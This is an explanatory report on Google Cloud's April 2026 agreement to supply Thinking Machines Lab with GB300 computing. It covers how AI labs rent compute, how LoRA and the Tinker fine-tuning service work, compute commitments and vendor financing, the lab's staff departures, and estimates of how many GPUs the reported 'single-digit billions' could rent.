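# The Google Cloud computing deal with Thinking Machines Lab, April 2026

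## How AI labs rent computing power

On 22 April 2026, Google Cloud announced an agreement to supply Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, with more computing power, using machines built on Nvidia's GB300 chips. Google Cloud did not publish a price. SiliconANGLE's *Google Cloud inks AI infrastructure deal with Thinking Machines* (2026) repeated a figure in the "single-digit billions" of dollars, which the news site TechCrunch got from an unnamed source.

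Google Cloud is the part of Google that rents out computers in its data centers, which customers use over the internet. It is one of many buyers of chips from Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that companies use to train and run AI models. The customer in this deal is Thinking Machines Lab, which Mira Murati, formerly the technology chief of OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), co-founded in February 2025 (Rumage, 2026, *Meet Thinking Machines Lab*). The lab rents computers partly to run its first product, Tinker, a paid service that developers use to adapt existing AI models to their own purposes.

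### Training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and inference

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that combines them with an input to produce an output. Training is the search for good weights. The training program feeds the model a stretch of text, the model assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the program measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. It then repeats the process with the next batch of text. Thinking Machines Lab's first open-weights model, which anyone may download and adapt, has 975 billion weights and was trained on 45 trillion tokens, according to the lab's *Inkling* (2026).

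At two bytes per weight, a common format, those weights alone take up nearly two terabytes, several times the memory of any single AI chip, and training needs much more memory for the other values it tracks. Engineers therefore spread the model and the text over hundreds or thousands of chips. The chips exchange results at every step, so one slow link delays them all. Training at this scale requires the chips to be close together on a fast network and to run without interruption for weeks or months.

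Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model for a particular use, for example on a law firm's documents. It takes far less data than the original training. It can also take far less memory with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the method Tinker relies on, in which the developer leaves the original weights fixed and trains only a small add-on. Thinking Machines Lab studied LoRA at length and, Rumage reports, found that it could rival full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets if the developer set it up correctly.

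In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts. It produces answers to a problem, a program or another model scores them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. After each update, the new weights have to reach the machines that generate the next answers. For a large model, this means transferring a large file repeatedly, which is why Google Cloud (2026) emphasized fast weight transfers when it announced the April agreement.

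Inference is running the finished model to produce answers. The model's weights don't change, so there is less to store and synchronise than in training, but a person is waiting for the answer. Google Cloud's *Scale a model on TPUs* lists latency, the delay before an answer arrives, as the new consideration at this stage, along with a different pattern of memory use. The machine has to keep a running record of each conversation it is serving. A small model can answer from a single chip, but a large one starts to need the same tightly connected machines as training. The same type of rented machine can do either job. According to NVIDIA, Thinking Machines Lab uses Google Cloud's GB300 machines to speed up training for Tinker, while OpenAI uses them for inference, including for ChatGPT.

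### GPUs and TPUs

Nearly all the arithmetic in these four jobs is matrix multiplication, which means multiplying large grids of numbers and adding up the results. An ordinary processor can do this, but slowly. A graphics processing unit (GPU) is faster because it has thousands of small arithmetic units that work at once, a design originally meant for computing the pixels of an image. Google designed its own chip, the tensor processing unit (TPU), for AI from the start. *How to Think About TPUs*, part of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, describes the TPU as basically a matrix-multiplication core attached to a stack of fast memory. Current GPUs for AI fit nearly the same description, and *How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling* (jianyuh, 2026) includes the heading "Why GPUs Look Like TPUs Now".

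The software differs, however. Most AI researchers write their programs in PyTorch, an open-source toolkit, and The Stack notes that its developers originally optimised it for CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its GPUs. To multiply matrices on an Nvidia chip, PyTorch runs a routine written and tuned for that chip. Such routines do not run on a TPU. Code for a TPU has to pass through a Google compiler called XLA, which translates whole sequences of operations for the chip.

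GPU programmers can run into unexpected problems on TPUs. *TorchTPU* (Basile, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes several cases from inside Google. The compiler has to start over whenever the input length changes, which happens constantly in language work. Google's earlier link between PyTorch and TPUs supported only jobs in which every process ran the same code, but in large PyTorch jobs one process often has extra work, such as logging. Developers also often set the size of one internal component of a model to 64, while current TPUs are most efficient at 128 or 256.

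A model's weights are only numbers, so a lab can move them from one kind of chip to the other, but it has to redo the code around them and the tuning. Google has been trying to reduce that work. With TorchTPU, which Basile and colleagues presented in April 2026, a developer is supposed to change one setting to "tpu" and leave the core of the program alone. In July, LMSYS (2026), a group that develops open-source AI software, published a similar promise for inference, in which a Google vice-president spoke of eliminating the "migration tax" between the chips. Both statements come from parties with TPUs to promote, and the TorchTPU engineers still listed the recompiling problem as unsolved. A lab whose code already runs well on Nvidia chips saves months of work by staying with them, though price and supply can be reasons to switch.

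### Reserved capacity and minimum spending

A developer can rent a single GPU from Google Cloud for an afternoon. Google Cloud also sells spare capacity at up to 91% off, but can take the machine back at any time. Neither option is available for the machines in the April agreement. Google Cloud's *Choose a consumption option* lists the A4X Max, Google's name for its virtual machines on GB300 racks, as available only by advance reservation.

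The customer tells its account team at Google how many machines it wants, from what date and for how long. Google checks what will be available and drafts a reservation for the customer to submit. The customer has exclusive use of the machines from the start date. When the reservation ends, Google Cloud deletes it and stops or deletes whatever is still running on the machines. Under the terms in Google Cloud's *Capacity overview*, the customer must pay for the full period even if it doesn't use the machines. If the reservation lasts a year or longer, the customer must also buy a commitment to the resources, which brings a discount.

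Those are list terms, but a customer spending billions negotiates its own contract, and such contracts are normally secret. The best public view of them came in October 2026, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed a prospectus to sell shares. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to minimum spending with Microsoft through May 2033, Google through July 2033 and Amazon through April 2036. If it spends less than the minimum at Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference, with some adjustments and exceptions. It can leave any of the three contracts only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that an amended filing in November put the minimums at $121.3 billion for Google, $110.0 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft,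 and that Anthropic pays only as the suppliers deliver the capacity.

Some contracts are less binding. Anthropic also agreed to spend "up to" $120.5 billion on capacity from SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, but either side may cancel on 90 days' notice after an initial period that ends in early 2027. The headline sums for SpaceX and Google don't show this difference in commitment.

Young AI companies rent computing power mostly because they can't afford to build their own data centers. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry's hardware, estimates that a large AI data center typically costs $44 billion for each gigawatt of power that reaches the servers. Thinking Machines Lab raised $2 billion in its first five months, one of the largest first rounds in Silicon Valley's history, but that would have paid for less than a twentieth of a one-gigawatt site. Large data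 centers also have long lead times, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025). A lab that waited for its own would fall behind. Even Anthropic, which had revenue of $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, began signing contracts for its own data centers only around the end of September, and partners will find the land and power and run the sites, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026).

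A lab that rents computing power may depend on a rival. Google trains the Gemini models, and Anthropic warned investors that its cloud suppliers could put their own needs first. The larger danger is that the lab owes a fixed bill even if its revenue falls. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, contrasts Anthropic's obligations with those of its customers, many of whom can cut their use or leave at little or no notice. Zinner calculates that Anthropic's computing cost about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025 and 55% of it a year later, because revenue grew faster than a bill agreed in advance. If revenue fell, the bill would take up a larger share of it, and a lab with few paying customers would be less able to absorb the cost.

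### Compute commitments and investments

A compute commitment is a lab's promise to buy a given amount of computing from a cloud provider over some period. In an investment, the investor pays the lab and usually gets shares in return. The same two companies often announce both in one press release, and reporters then put both in one headline.

In April 2026, a day before the Google Cloud announcement, Anthropic committed to pay Amazon more than $100 billion over ten years for up to five gigawatts of computing, and Amazon invested $5 billion in Anthropic with an option for up to $20 billion more, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). Adding these sums together would be meaningless, since Anthropic pays one and Amazon pays the other. In June, Fortune (2026) reported a figure of roughly $74 billion, which was the paper value of the stake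 Amazon already held in Anthropic, not a payment between the companies.

The two flows can still depend on each other. Zinner writes that $15 billion of Amazon's later money becomes available in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches milestones in computing capacity under its commercial agreements with Amazon. When a supplier invests in or lends to a customer, the arrangement is usually called vendor financing. Critics worry that it lets a supplier pay for its own sales.

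A supplier can also help by guaranteeing debt instead of providing cash. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how investors committed $34.5 billion in loans to a company set up to buy more than a gigawatt of TPU systems and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which profits when more TPUs go into service, promised to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Most of the protected debt pays 5.75% interest and the unprotected part pays 8.5%, though the protected lenders are also repaid first, which explains some of the difference. It would be wrong to count the $30 billion as an investment in Anthropic or a purchase by Anthropic.

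In March 2026, Thinking Machines Lab (2026) announced that it would deploy at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's coming Vera Rubin systems and that Nvidia had made "a significant investment" in the lab. It did not give a dollar figure for either. Google Cloud's description of the April agreement covered only the supply of computing and did not mention Google buying shares.

### Gigawatts, GPUs and dollars

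The March deal was stated in gigawatts and the April deal in dollars, which makes them hard to compare. A gigawatt is a unit of electrical power, about the output of a large nuclear plant (Quartz, 2026). A site's power supply limits how many chips it can run at once. Companies do not always specify whether they mean the power that reaches the servers or the power used by the whole facility, including cooling. Epoch AI's cost estimate is $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, but about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power.

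Foxconn, which assembles Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, estimates that a gigawatt of them would take up to 3,557 racks at roughly $9.1 million each and cost up to $47 billion in total, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. The racks would account for about $32 billion and everything else for $15 billion, close to Epoch AI's split of $30 billion and $14 billion. The broker Bernstein gave a lower estimate of $35 billion per gigawatt for an earlier generation of Nvidia racks, while Nvidia itself gave a higher one of $50–60 billion, as *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reported.

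GPU count is probably the worst of the measures for comparing different generations of hardware, though it looks more concrete. If each Vera Rubin rack holds 72 GPUs, as the GB300 racks do, Foxconn's gigawatt contains about 256,000 of them, or nearly four kilowatts of site power per GPU. AESOP Academy (2026) lists roughly 300 megawatts and an estimated 220,000 GPUs for SpaceX's Colossus 1 site near Memphis, which Anthropic began renting in May 2026. That is about 1.4 kilowatts per GPU. The GPU counts are within a fifth of each other, but the power differs by more than a factor of three. The older GPUs at Colossus 1 each draw less power and do much less computation.

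The dollar value of a computing deal depends on how long it runs and what it covers. Anthropic's first agreements with SpaceX came to $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, nearly $45 billion in all. Dividing that total by 220,000 GPUs would not give the price per GPU, because the payments also covered capacity at a second site, according to the passage of SpaceX's filing quoted by Willison (2026). The same passage shows that either party could leave on 90 days' notice. Long terms also inflate totals. By November 2026, Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, had reached $900.9 billion, of which $70.7 billion fell due within twelve months of the end of September, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

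The public knows the rough value of the April agreement, "single-digit billions" of dollars, but not its length, the number of GPUs or the power capacity in megawatts. That sum could pay for a large cluster for two years or a smaller one for five. The deal is still well below the March plan, since a gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems would cost tens of billions of dollars to build.

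## Thinking Machines Lab before the deal, 2025 to March 2026

### Founding and first funding

Mira Murati left OpenAI in late 2024 and founded Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025 with five other former OpenAI researchers: John Schulman, Barret Zoph, Lilian Weng, Andrew Tulloch and Luke Metz. She gathered a team of about 30, including people from Meta and the French AI company Mistral. The lab is a public benefit corporation, so its charter commits it to a public purpose as well as to profit. Rumage reports that Murati's votes outweigh those of the rest of the board, which is unusual even among AI startups.

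The lab set out to build AI systems that people could adapt to their own fields. It also promised to share its research, because it thought too few labs knew how to train the leading models. Its plan requires computing power to train its own models and to run the machines on which customers adapt theirs.

Early in 2025 the lab was reportedly seeking $1 billion from investors (SiliconANGLE, 2025). It raised about $2 billion. The round closed on 14 July 2025 at a valuation of $12 billion, according to TechCrunch's *Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab is worth $12B in seed round*. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led the round, and other investors included the AI chip companies Nvidia and AMD. The lab had no revenue or products yet, as Reuters noted in *Mira Murati’s AI startup Thinking Machines valued at $12 billion*.

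Other reported valuations for the same round differ mostly because some include the new investment and others do not. Bloomberg's *Murati’s Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025) put the lab's value at $10 billion before the investment. Adding the $2 billion of new cash gives the $12 billion that the lab later confirmed. At that valuation, the new investors would own about a sixth of the company. TechCrunch compared the same two numbers and concluded that the valuation had risen sharply within a month, but Bloomberg's wording suggests that it had not changed. Axios' *AI startup founders are in flux* (2026) is harder to reconcile with these figures, because it put the value before the investment at $8 billion, which would mean $10 billion afterwards.

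By the time the round closed, the lab already had a deal with Google Cloud. The same July TechCrunch article mentioned an earlier agreement to power the lab's models, and Google Cloud later confirmed that the two companies began working together in 2025. Neither gave the price or the number and type of chips. The agreement came at least two and a half months before the lab had anything to sell, so its first purpose must have been research and development.

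### What a Tinker customer does

Thinking Machines Lab launched Tinker on 1 October 2025. At first the lab gave free access to researchers and developers from a waiting list, and planned to start charging within weeks. It opened the service to everyone in December, SiliconANGLE reported. The early users were mostly academics. A group at Princeton trained models to prove mathematical theorems, and a chemistry group at Stanford fine-tuned one to reason about chemical problems. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used reinforcement learning to train a 32-billion-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba on AI control tasks. AI control is the study of how to use AI models safely even if they might misbehave.

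The customer writes a short program in the Python language, which runs on an ordinary computer without a GPU. This program contains the training data, the loss function (the formula that measures the model's error) and the loop that decides what to do next. The heavy arithmetic happens on the lab's GPUs, and the customer's program requests it over the internet with a few commands. Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker* and Thinking Machines Lab's *TrainingClient*, two pages of the service's documentation, set out the main ones. A typical job goes like this:

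1. The program chooses a base model and calls `create_lora_training_client`. Tinker assigns the job to a group of machines.
2. The program calls `forward_backward` and sends a batch of examples. The GPUs run the examples through the model, measure the error, and work backwards through the model's layers to calculate how a small change in each trained weight would affect that error. The results are called gradients.
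3. The program calls `optim_step`. The GPUs use the gradients to adjust the trained weights slightly, following a standard rule called Adam.
4. The program calls `sample` when it wants to see what the model now produces. The GPUs generate text with the updated weights and send it back.
5. The program calls `save_state` to store its progress. The customer can also download the trained weights and run the model with another company.

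To train a model on worked examples, the program repeats `forward_backward` and `optim_step` until the error stops falling. For reinforcement learning, it starts each round by calling `sample` to generate attempts, scores them itself, for instance by running a proof checker, and passes the attempts and scores to the next `forward_backward`.

A Tinker customer can switch from a small model to a very large one by changing one piece of text in the program. The models range from about 1 billion weights to more than 1 trillion, and include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. If a GPU fails during the job, the lab deals with it. The customer still needs the expertise to choose the data, the loss function and the settings, and many fine-tuning jobs fail because the customer chooses these badly.

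### How LoRA lets customers share one model

Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices. Suppose that one of them, *W*, has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which makes about 16.8 million weights. Full fine-tuning can change every one of them. LoRA leaves *W* as it is and adds a correction. In Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, the lab's 2025 study of the method, the formula is

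$$W' = W + \gamma BA$$

*A* and *B* are thin matrices that change during training, and γ is a fixed number that scales the correction. *A* has *r* rows and 4,096 columns, and *B* has 4,096 rows and *r* columns, where *r* is called the rank. The product of *B* and *A* is the same size as *W*, but training only has to find *r* × (4,096 + 4,096) numbers. At rank 1, LoRA trains 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million. At rank 32, it trains 262,144, one sixty-fourth of the original count.

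In exchange, the correction can take only certain forms. At rank 1, every row of *BA* is a multiple of the same row. A higher rank allows more complicated corrections but takes more memory. *B* starts as all zeros, so the model behaves exactly as it did before until the first training step changes *B*.

A real model has many such matrices. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has 8 billion weights. Rank-1 LoRA on all of its matrices trains about 3 million numbers, fewer than one for every 2,500 weights. Rank-256 LoRA trains 700 million, which is about 9% of the number of weights in the model.

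Training so few numbers saves a great deal of memory. Full fine-tuning requires storing each weight, its gradient and two running averages, often at four bytes each. That makes 16 bytes per weight, compared with two for a model that only generates text. For one of the larger models that Tinker offered at launch, a Qwen model with 235 billion weights, the totals are roughly 3.8 terabytes and 0.47 terabytes. With LoRA, only the numbers in *A* and *B* need the extra storage, so training takes only slightly more GPUs than running the model.

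LoRA also lets customers share one copy of the model. Since no customer's training changes *W*, the lab can load it once and keep a separate *A* and *B* for each customer. When a batch of text from several customers arrives, the GPUs multiply all of it by *W* together, then add the correction from each customer's pair to that customer's results. Ten customers who each fine-tuned their own copy of the Qwen model would need 4.7 terabytes for the weights alone, while with LoRA they need 0.47 terabytes plus ten small pairs. One server can also hold many customers' versions of a model this way and generate text from all of them at once.

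Researchers disagreed about whether LoRA produced worse models than full fine-tuning. The lab's team compared the two methods on models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, using LoRA ranks from 1 to 512. They tried many learning rates (the size of each adjustment) for each combination so that a poorly chosen rate would not decide the result. On two public datasets of instructions and reasoning problems, high-rank LoRA learned as fast as full fine-tuning. Low-rank LoRA kept up at first but then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks.

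In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, even rank 1 matched full fine-tuning, as the team had expected from a rough calculation. A score of right or wrong carries about one bit of information, however long the answer is. Training on 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each therefore supplies about 320,000 bits, and a rank-1 correction to Llama-3.1-8B has almost ten times that many trainable numbers.

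The team also found that LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning when the dataset was too large for its rank. In some tests, large batches also hurt its performance more than that of full fine-tuning, whatever the rank. LoRA did clearly worse when applied only to the model's attention layers, as the original 2021 paper had recommended, and it needed a learning rate about ten times higher than full fine-tuning. The lab had a commercial interest in the result, since it launched a LoRA service at about the same time. But the tests used public models and datasets, and Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing AI models, has published instructions for reproducing them.

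LoRA saves much less arithmetic than memory. According to Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, it needs about 67% of the computation of full fine-tuning. Each step of full fine-tuning has three blocks of multiplication of about equal size: running the text through the model, tracing the error back through the layers, and working out the change to each weight. LoRA avoids most of the third block, but the text and the error still have to pass through every layer of the original model. A customer who trains only 3 million weights therefore still needs GPUs that can run the original model, which has 8 billion.

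### Why Tinker needs a standing pool of GPUs

The lab groups its training machines into what it calls worker pools. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Under the Hood*, the machines in a pool work in lock-step through a repeating "clock cycle". In each cycle they carry out the `forward_backward` and `optim_step` requests that have come in, often for several customers' models. A cycle lasts about ten seconds, according to the lab's *Async and Futures*.

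A request that arrives just after a cycle has started waits for the next one. If a customer's program sends `forward_backward`, waits for the answer and then sends `optim_step`, one training step takes three cycles. If it sends both at once, the step takes one cycle, which cuts the time for a thousand steps from about eight hours to just under three. A small batch takes as long as a large one because the cycle is the same length for everyone.

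The lab accepts these delays because sharing keeps the GPUs busy. A single customer's job has many gaps, such as when the program scores answers or prepares the next batch. In a shared pool, the GPUs work on other customers' batches during those gaps instead of sitting idle as they would on private machines. Sharing also helps with small batches, which often get more learning out of each example but would leave most of a large machine unused if they ran alone.

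The pool has to be running before customers arrive. If the lab rented GPUs only when a request came in, it would have to find free machines and load hundreds of gigabytes of weights onto them for work that takes seconds. Customers can share a copy of *W* only if they are training the same base model, so every model on the list needs its own GPUs, even if fewer customers use it. Generating text takes additional capacity. The documentation warns that a sampling request that usually takes a minute can take much longer when the system is busy, and asks customers not to cancel and resend slow requests because that adds to the load.

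Thinking Machines Lab charges customers only for the computing they use, so it bears the cost of reserved GPUs that sit idle. At the launch, the lab described the machines as its "internal clusters", but it may not have owned them. In April 2026, Google Cloud listed several of its services that the lab was using to build Tinker, including the software that coordinates large groups of machines.

The lab probably needed billions of dollars of computing more for training its own models than for serving fine-tuning customers. LoRA does poorly when the training resembles a model's original training on trillions of tokens, because a small correction can't hold that much information. To produce its own model, the lab had to train all the weights, which takes the full amount of memory.

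### Departures, October 2025 to January 2026

In the summer of 2025, Meta offered large pay packages to several Thinking Machines Lab researchers, all of whom declined. According to The Information, Murati told her staff that this was no reason to gloat, since the lab hadn't yet built a product.

Tulloch was the first co-founder to leave. Rumage reports that he had turned down a six-year contract from Meta worth up to $1.5 billion, but he joined Meta in October 2025, the month Tinker launched. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reported his exit the following September. In November 2025 the lab hired Soumith Chintala, a co-creator of PyTorch, from Meta.

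On 14 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it had hired Zoph, the lab's former chief technology officer, along with Metz and founding team member Sam Schoenholz. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) reports the two companies' conflicting accounts of Zoph's exit. According to the publication Core Memory, Murati told her staff that the lab had dismissed him for "unethical conduct". Fidji Simo, the OpenAI executive who hired him, wrote in a memo that Zoph had told Murati on the Monday that he was considering leaving, that she fired him on the Wednesday, and that OpenAI did not share the lab's concerns. Zoph and the two companies did not comment on the record for the article.

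Murati named Chintala the new technology chief the same day, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati’s AI Startup* (2026). Reports followed on 15 January that two more researchers were leaving, Lia Guy for OpenAI and Ian O'Connell for a destination that Kahn and Goldman did not give. By then, three of the six co-founders had left within about four months. Weng became the fourth in July 2026, when she too returned to OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *She left the AI race over her health*.

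A shortage of computing power may have contributed to the January departures, but the evidence is thin. A former OpenAI researcher in contact with the lab's staff told Kahn and Goldman that money was the larger reason, and that an unclear product direction had frustrated some employees, though the lab had since resolved that problem. The reporters themselves suggested that young labs might not be able to get enough GPUs for the research they wanted to do, but they quoted nobody who had left for that reason. They did report that established labs order so many chips that Nvidia treats them as priority customers, which puts small buyers at a disadvantage.

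### The Nvidia agreement of 10 March 2026

Less than two months later, Thinking Machines Lab announced a "multi-year strategic partnership" with Nvidia to deploy at least one gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems, the generation that follows Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The target for deployment was early 2027. The lab planned to use the machines to train its frontier models and run its services for customising AI. The two companies also agreed to work together on training and serving systems designed for Nvidia's chips, and to widen access to advanced and open models for businesses, universities and other research institutions.

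Nvidia also made what the announcement called "a significant investment" in the lab, having taken part in its seed round the year before. The lab was trying to raise a larger round from other investors at the time. Neither company disclosed the size of the investment, what share of the lab it bought, or whether any of it depended on the lab buying Nvidia hardware. Some analysts already objected that Nvidia was financing its own customers through deals of this kind.

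A gigawatt of computing can cost around $50 billion, according to industry executives cited in Reuters' *AI startup Thinking Machines clinches capital and a major chip supply deal*. This is close to the estimates from Foxconn and Epoch AI, and about four times what investors had valued the lab at eight months earlier. The lab cannot have had that much money in March 2026. However, the figure covers building and equipping such a site, and depending on who owns the machines, the lab may never have to pay that sum or may pay for them gradually.

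The announcement is vague about who would own the systems. The lab and Nvidia wrote that they would "deploy" them, which could mean several things. The lab could buy the racks with borrowed money. A cloud provider could buy them and rent them to the lab, as Google Cloud does with its current Nvidia machines. Investors could also set up a separate company to buy the hardware and lease it out, as they later did with Anthropic's TPUs. Reuters wrote that the lab would "procure" the processors, which sounds more like a purchase, but a company can also procure computing by renting it.

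The announcement also does not name a site, a data-center operator or a source of electricity. Large data centers take so long to build that, for the first machines to run in early 2027, work on some of the buildings and power connections must already have been under way in March 2026, presumably under someone else's control. The target may cover only the first machines, since the companies gave no date for the full gigawatt. They also did not say what would happen if the lab could not raise enough money to use it all.

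Even on schedule, the Vera Rubin systems were nearly a year away. Schulman, the lab's chief scientist, had said on a podcast that it would release its own models in 2026, according to Rumage, so it had to train them on machines that were already available. The first, Inkling, came out that July, trained on what Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) described as Nvidia's latest AI infrastructure. Tinker's customers also needed GPUs in the meantime. Google Cloud's GB300 machines, from the Blackwell generation, were ready to rent by April 2026.

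## The agreement of 22 April 2026

Google Cloud announced the new agreement at Cloud Next, its conference in Las Vegas, six weeks after the lab's deal with Nvidia. The company described the machines and the lab's plans for them in some detail in its press release but left out most of the contract's terms.

### What Google Cloud announced

Google Cloud said it had signed a new agreement to give Thinking Machines Lab more computing capacity for research, platform development and training frontier models. The lab would use A4X Max virtual machines, which run on Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a liquid-cooled rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra GPUs wired to work as one computer. Each virtual machine has four GPUs, so a full rack provides 18 virtual machines.

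Google Cloud called the lab one of its first customers for the GB300 NVL72 and reported that, in early tests, the lab's training and serving ran twice as fast as on the previous generation of GPUs. The lab must therefore have had some of the machines before 22 April, though Google Cloud did not give the date or size of the tests.

The lab was already using several other Google services to build its models and Tinker. Google Cloud listed Google Kubernetes Engine, which assigns work to large groups of machines; Cluster Director, which repairs some faults automatically; the Spanner database; and the storage products Cloud Storage and Anywhere Cache. The lab had added its own cache on the machines so it could keep training while it served customers.

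Google Cloud sells all of this as the AI Hypercomputer, its combined offer of AI chips, networks, storage and software. The offer includes TPUs, but Google Cloud mentioned only Nvidia's AI chips in this announcement. Mark Lohmeyer, the Google Cloud vice-president in charge of AI infrastructure, also advertised the offer's "flexible consumption models", meaning the different ways a customer can book and pay. Google Cloud rents out the A4X Max only by reservation, however, which limits the lab's choice.

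Some coverage called this the lab's first deal with a cloud provider, which seems to conflict with Google Cloud's headline about "expanded" use. Google Cloud's version is more reliable, since the two companies had worked together since 2025. The trade press article *Google Cloud expands AI deal with Thinking Machines Lab* (Mitchell, 2026) also described the new arrangement as an extension of the existing one. The confusion may have arisen because the April agreement was probably the lab's first cloud deal with a reported price.

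Press coverage also described the agreement as non-exclusive, so the lab may rent from other cloud providers. This fits SiliconANGLE's report that the lab would move "some of its workloads" to the A4X Max machines. A non-exclusive agreement also leaves the lab free to choose who will host the Vera Rubin systems that it agreed in March to deploy with Nvidia.

### Where the price comes from

SiliconANGLE and eWeek both put the deal in the "single-digit billions", but they relay the same TechCrunch report, so the second article adds no support to the first. SiliconANGLE attributed the figure to "a source" who had spoken to TechCrunch. eWeek's *Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab Lands Billion-Dollar Google Cloud Deal* (2026) attributed it to "sources familiar with the deal", also via TechCrunch, and noted that the exact figure was not public. Mitchell, writing two days after the announcement,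 gave no price.

Taken literally, the phrase covers anything from $1 billion to just under $10 billion, and the plural suggests at least two. It's also unclear whether the value is the least the lab has to pay, the most it can spend, or an estimate of what it will probably use. These sums could be very different, as they are in Anthropic's "up to" contract with SpaceX. The value might also include what remained of the 2025 agreement.

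The figure is plausible, however, because a similar company signed a deal of that size two months later. Reflection is an AI startup that, like Thinking Machines Lab, works on open models and has Nvidia as an investor. According to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026), Reflection agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month, after an initial period, from July 2026 through 2029 for GB300 chips and other hardware at the Colossus 2 data center. Forty-two months at the full rate would come to $6.3 billion.

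### What neither company disclosed

The public sometimes learns more about a computing deal, as it did when Microsoft signed a contract with the data-center company IREN in November 2025. Microsoft agreed to pay about $9.7 billion over five years for the use of GB300 GPUs, and IREN reported the terms to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. TechInformed reported that the GPUs will go into four data centers at Childress, Texas, with about 200 megawatts of power for the computers. IREN planned to deliver them in stages during 2026. Microsoft pays 20% of the price of each stage in advance and is credited for that payment after the 24th month of service.

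Google Cloud and Thinking Machines Lab did not publish the exact price, the length of the contract, the number of GPUs or the location of the data centers. The lab is a private company and doesn't have to disclose these details in public filings. One contract of a few billion dollars is presumably too small for Google's parent company, Alphabet, to report separately.

The companies also did not say whether the lab has to spend a minimum amount. It probably does, since Google Cloud's standard terms require customers to pay for reserved machines even when they sit idle. But the lab may have negotiated different terms, such as the right to delay some deliveries or return machines it doesn't need.

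There is no evidence that the lab has priority over other customers. It was "one of the first" to use the GB300 machines, but that doesn't mean Google Cloud promised to serve it first when the next machines arrive. Such a promise would have been valuable in April 2026. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm that also helps AI labs find GPUs to rent, reported that customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. Exclusive use of the reserved machines is a standard term, so it isn't evidence of priority either.

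Google Cloud has not mentioned buying shares in the lab, which does not rule out a purchase. However, the companies would have had little obvious reason to hide a stake bought as part of the April agreement. In March, the lab and Nvidia announced their supply deal and Nvidia's investment together, and the lab's law firm, Wilson Sonsini (2026), reported advising on both.

### How many GPUs the money could rent

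The reported value can be turned into a rough number of GPUs if one assumes a price and a length for the contract. A year has 8,760 hours, so

$$\text{GPUs} = \frac{\text{value}}{8{,}760 \times \text{hourly price} \times \text{years}}$$

SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* puts the retail price of a GB300 GPU at $5.00 an hour. At that price, one GPU costs $131,400 over three years (8,760 hours a year × 3 × $5.00). A contract worth $2 billion would pay for about 15,200 GPUs, which fill 211 racks. A contract worth $9 billion would pay for about 68,500, or 951 racks.

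A customer this large might pay less than the retail price. Compute Desk's *What does a B300 cost?* reports that B300s actually rented for around $4.03 an hour in April 2026. The B300 is the same generation of GPU as the GB300, but in smaller servers. The table shows the result for both prices and for different contract lengths.

| Price per GPU per hour | Length of contract | GPUs for $2 billion | GPUs for $9 billion |
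|---|---|---|---|
| $4.03 | 1 year | 56,700 | 254,900 |
| $4.03 | 3 years | 18,900 | 85,000 |
| $4.03 | 5 years | 11,300 | 51,000 |
| $5.00 | 1 year | 45,700 | 205,500 |
| $5.00 | 3 years | 15,200 | 68,500 |
| $5.00 | 5 years | 9,100 | 41,100 |

Switching between the two prices changes the number of GPUs by about a quarter, while lengthening the contract from one year to five divides it by five. At $5.00 an hour, $2 billion buys 400 million hours of GPU time, whether the lab uses it on 15,200 GPUs for three years or on 9,100 for five. A shorter contract gives the lab a larger cluster, so it can train a given model sooner, but it also has to pay sooner.

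A one-year contract for $9 billion is very unlikely. It would require more than 200,000 GPUs at once, and the lab would owe four and a half times its seed round within twelve months. SemiAnalysis reported in *The Great GPU Shortage* that smaller AI labs mostly rented for one to three years, although more were seeking four years or longer. The largest labs usually signed for four or five years and took at least 50 megawatts, enough for about 24,000 GB300 GPUs. At $5.00 per GPU-hour, renting that many for five years would cost $5.3 billion, near the middle of the range reported for Thinking Machines Lab. The April agreement could therefore be about the size of one ordinary contract for a leading lab.

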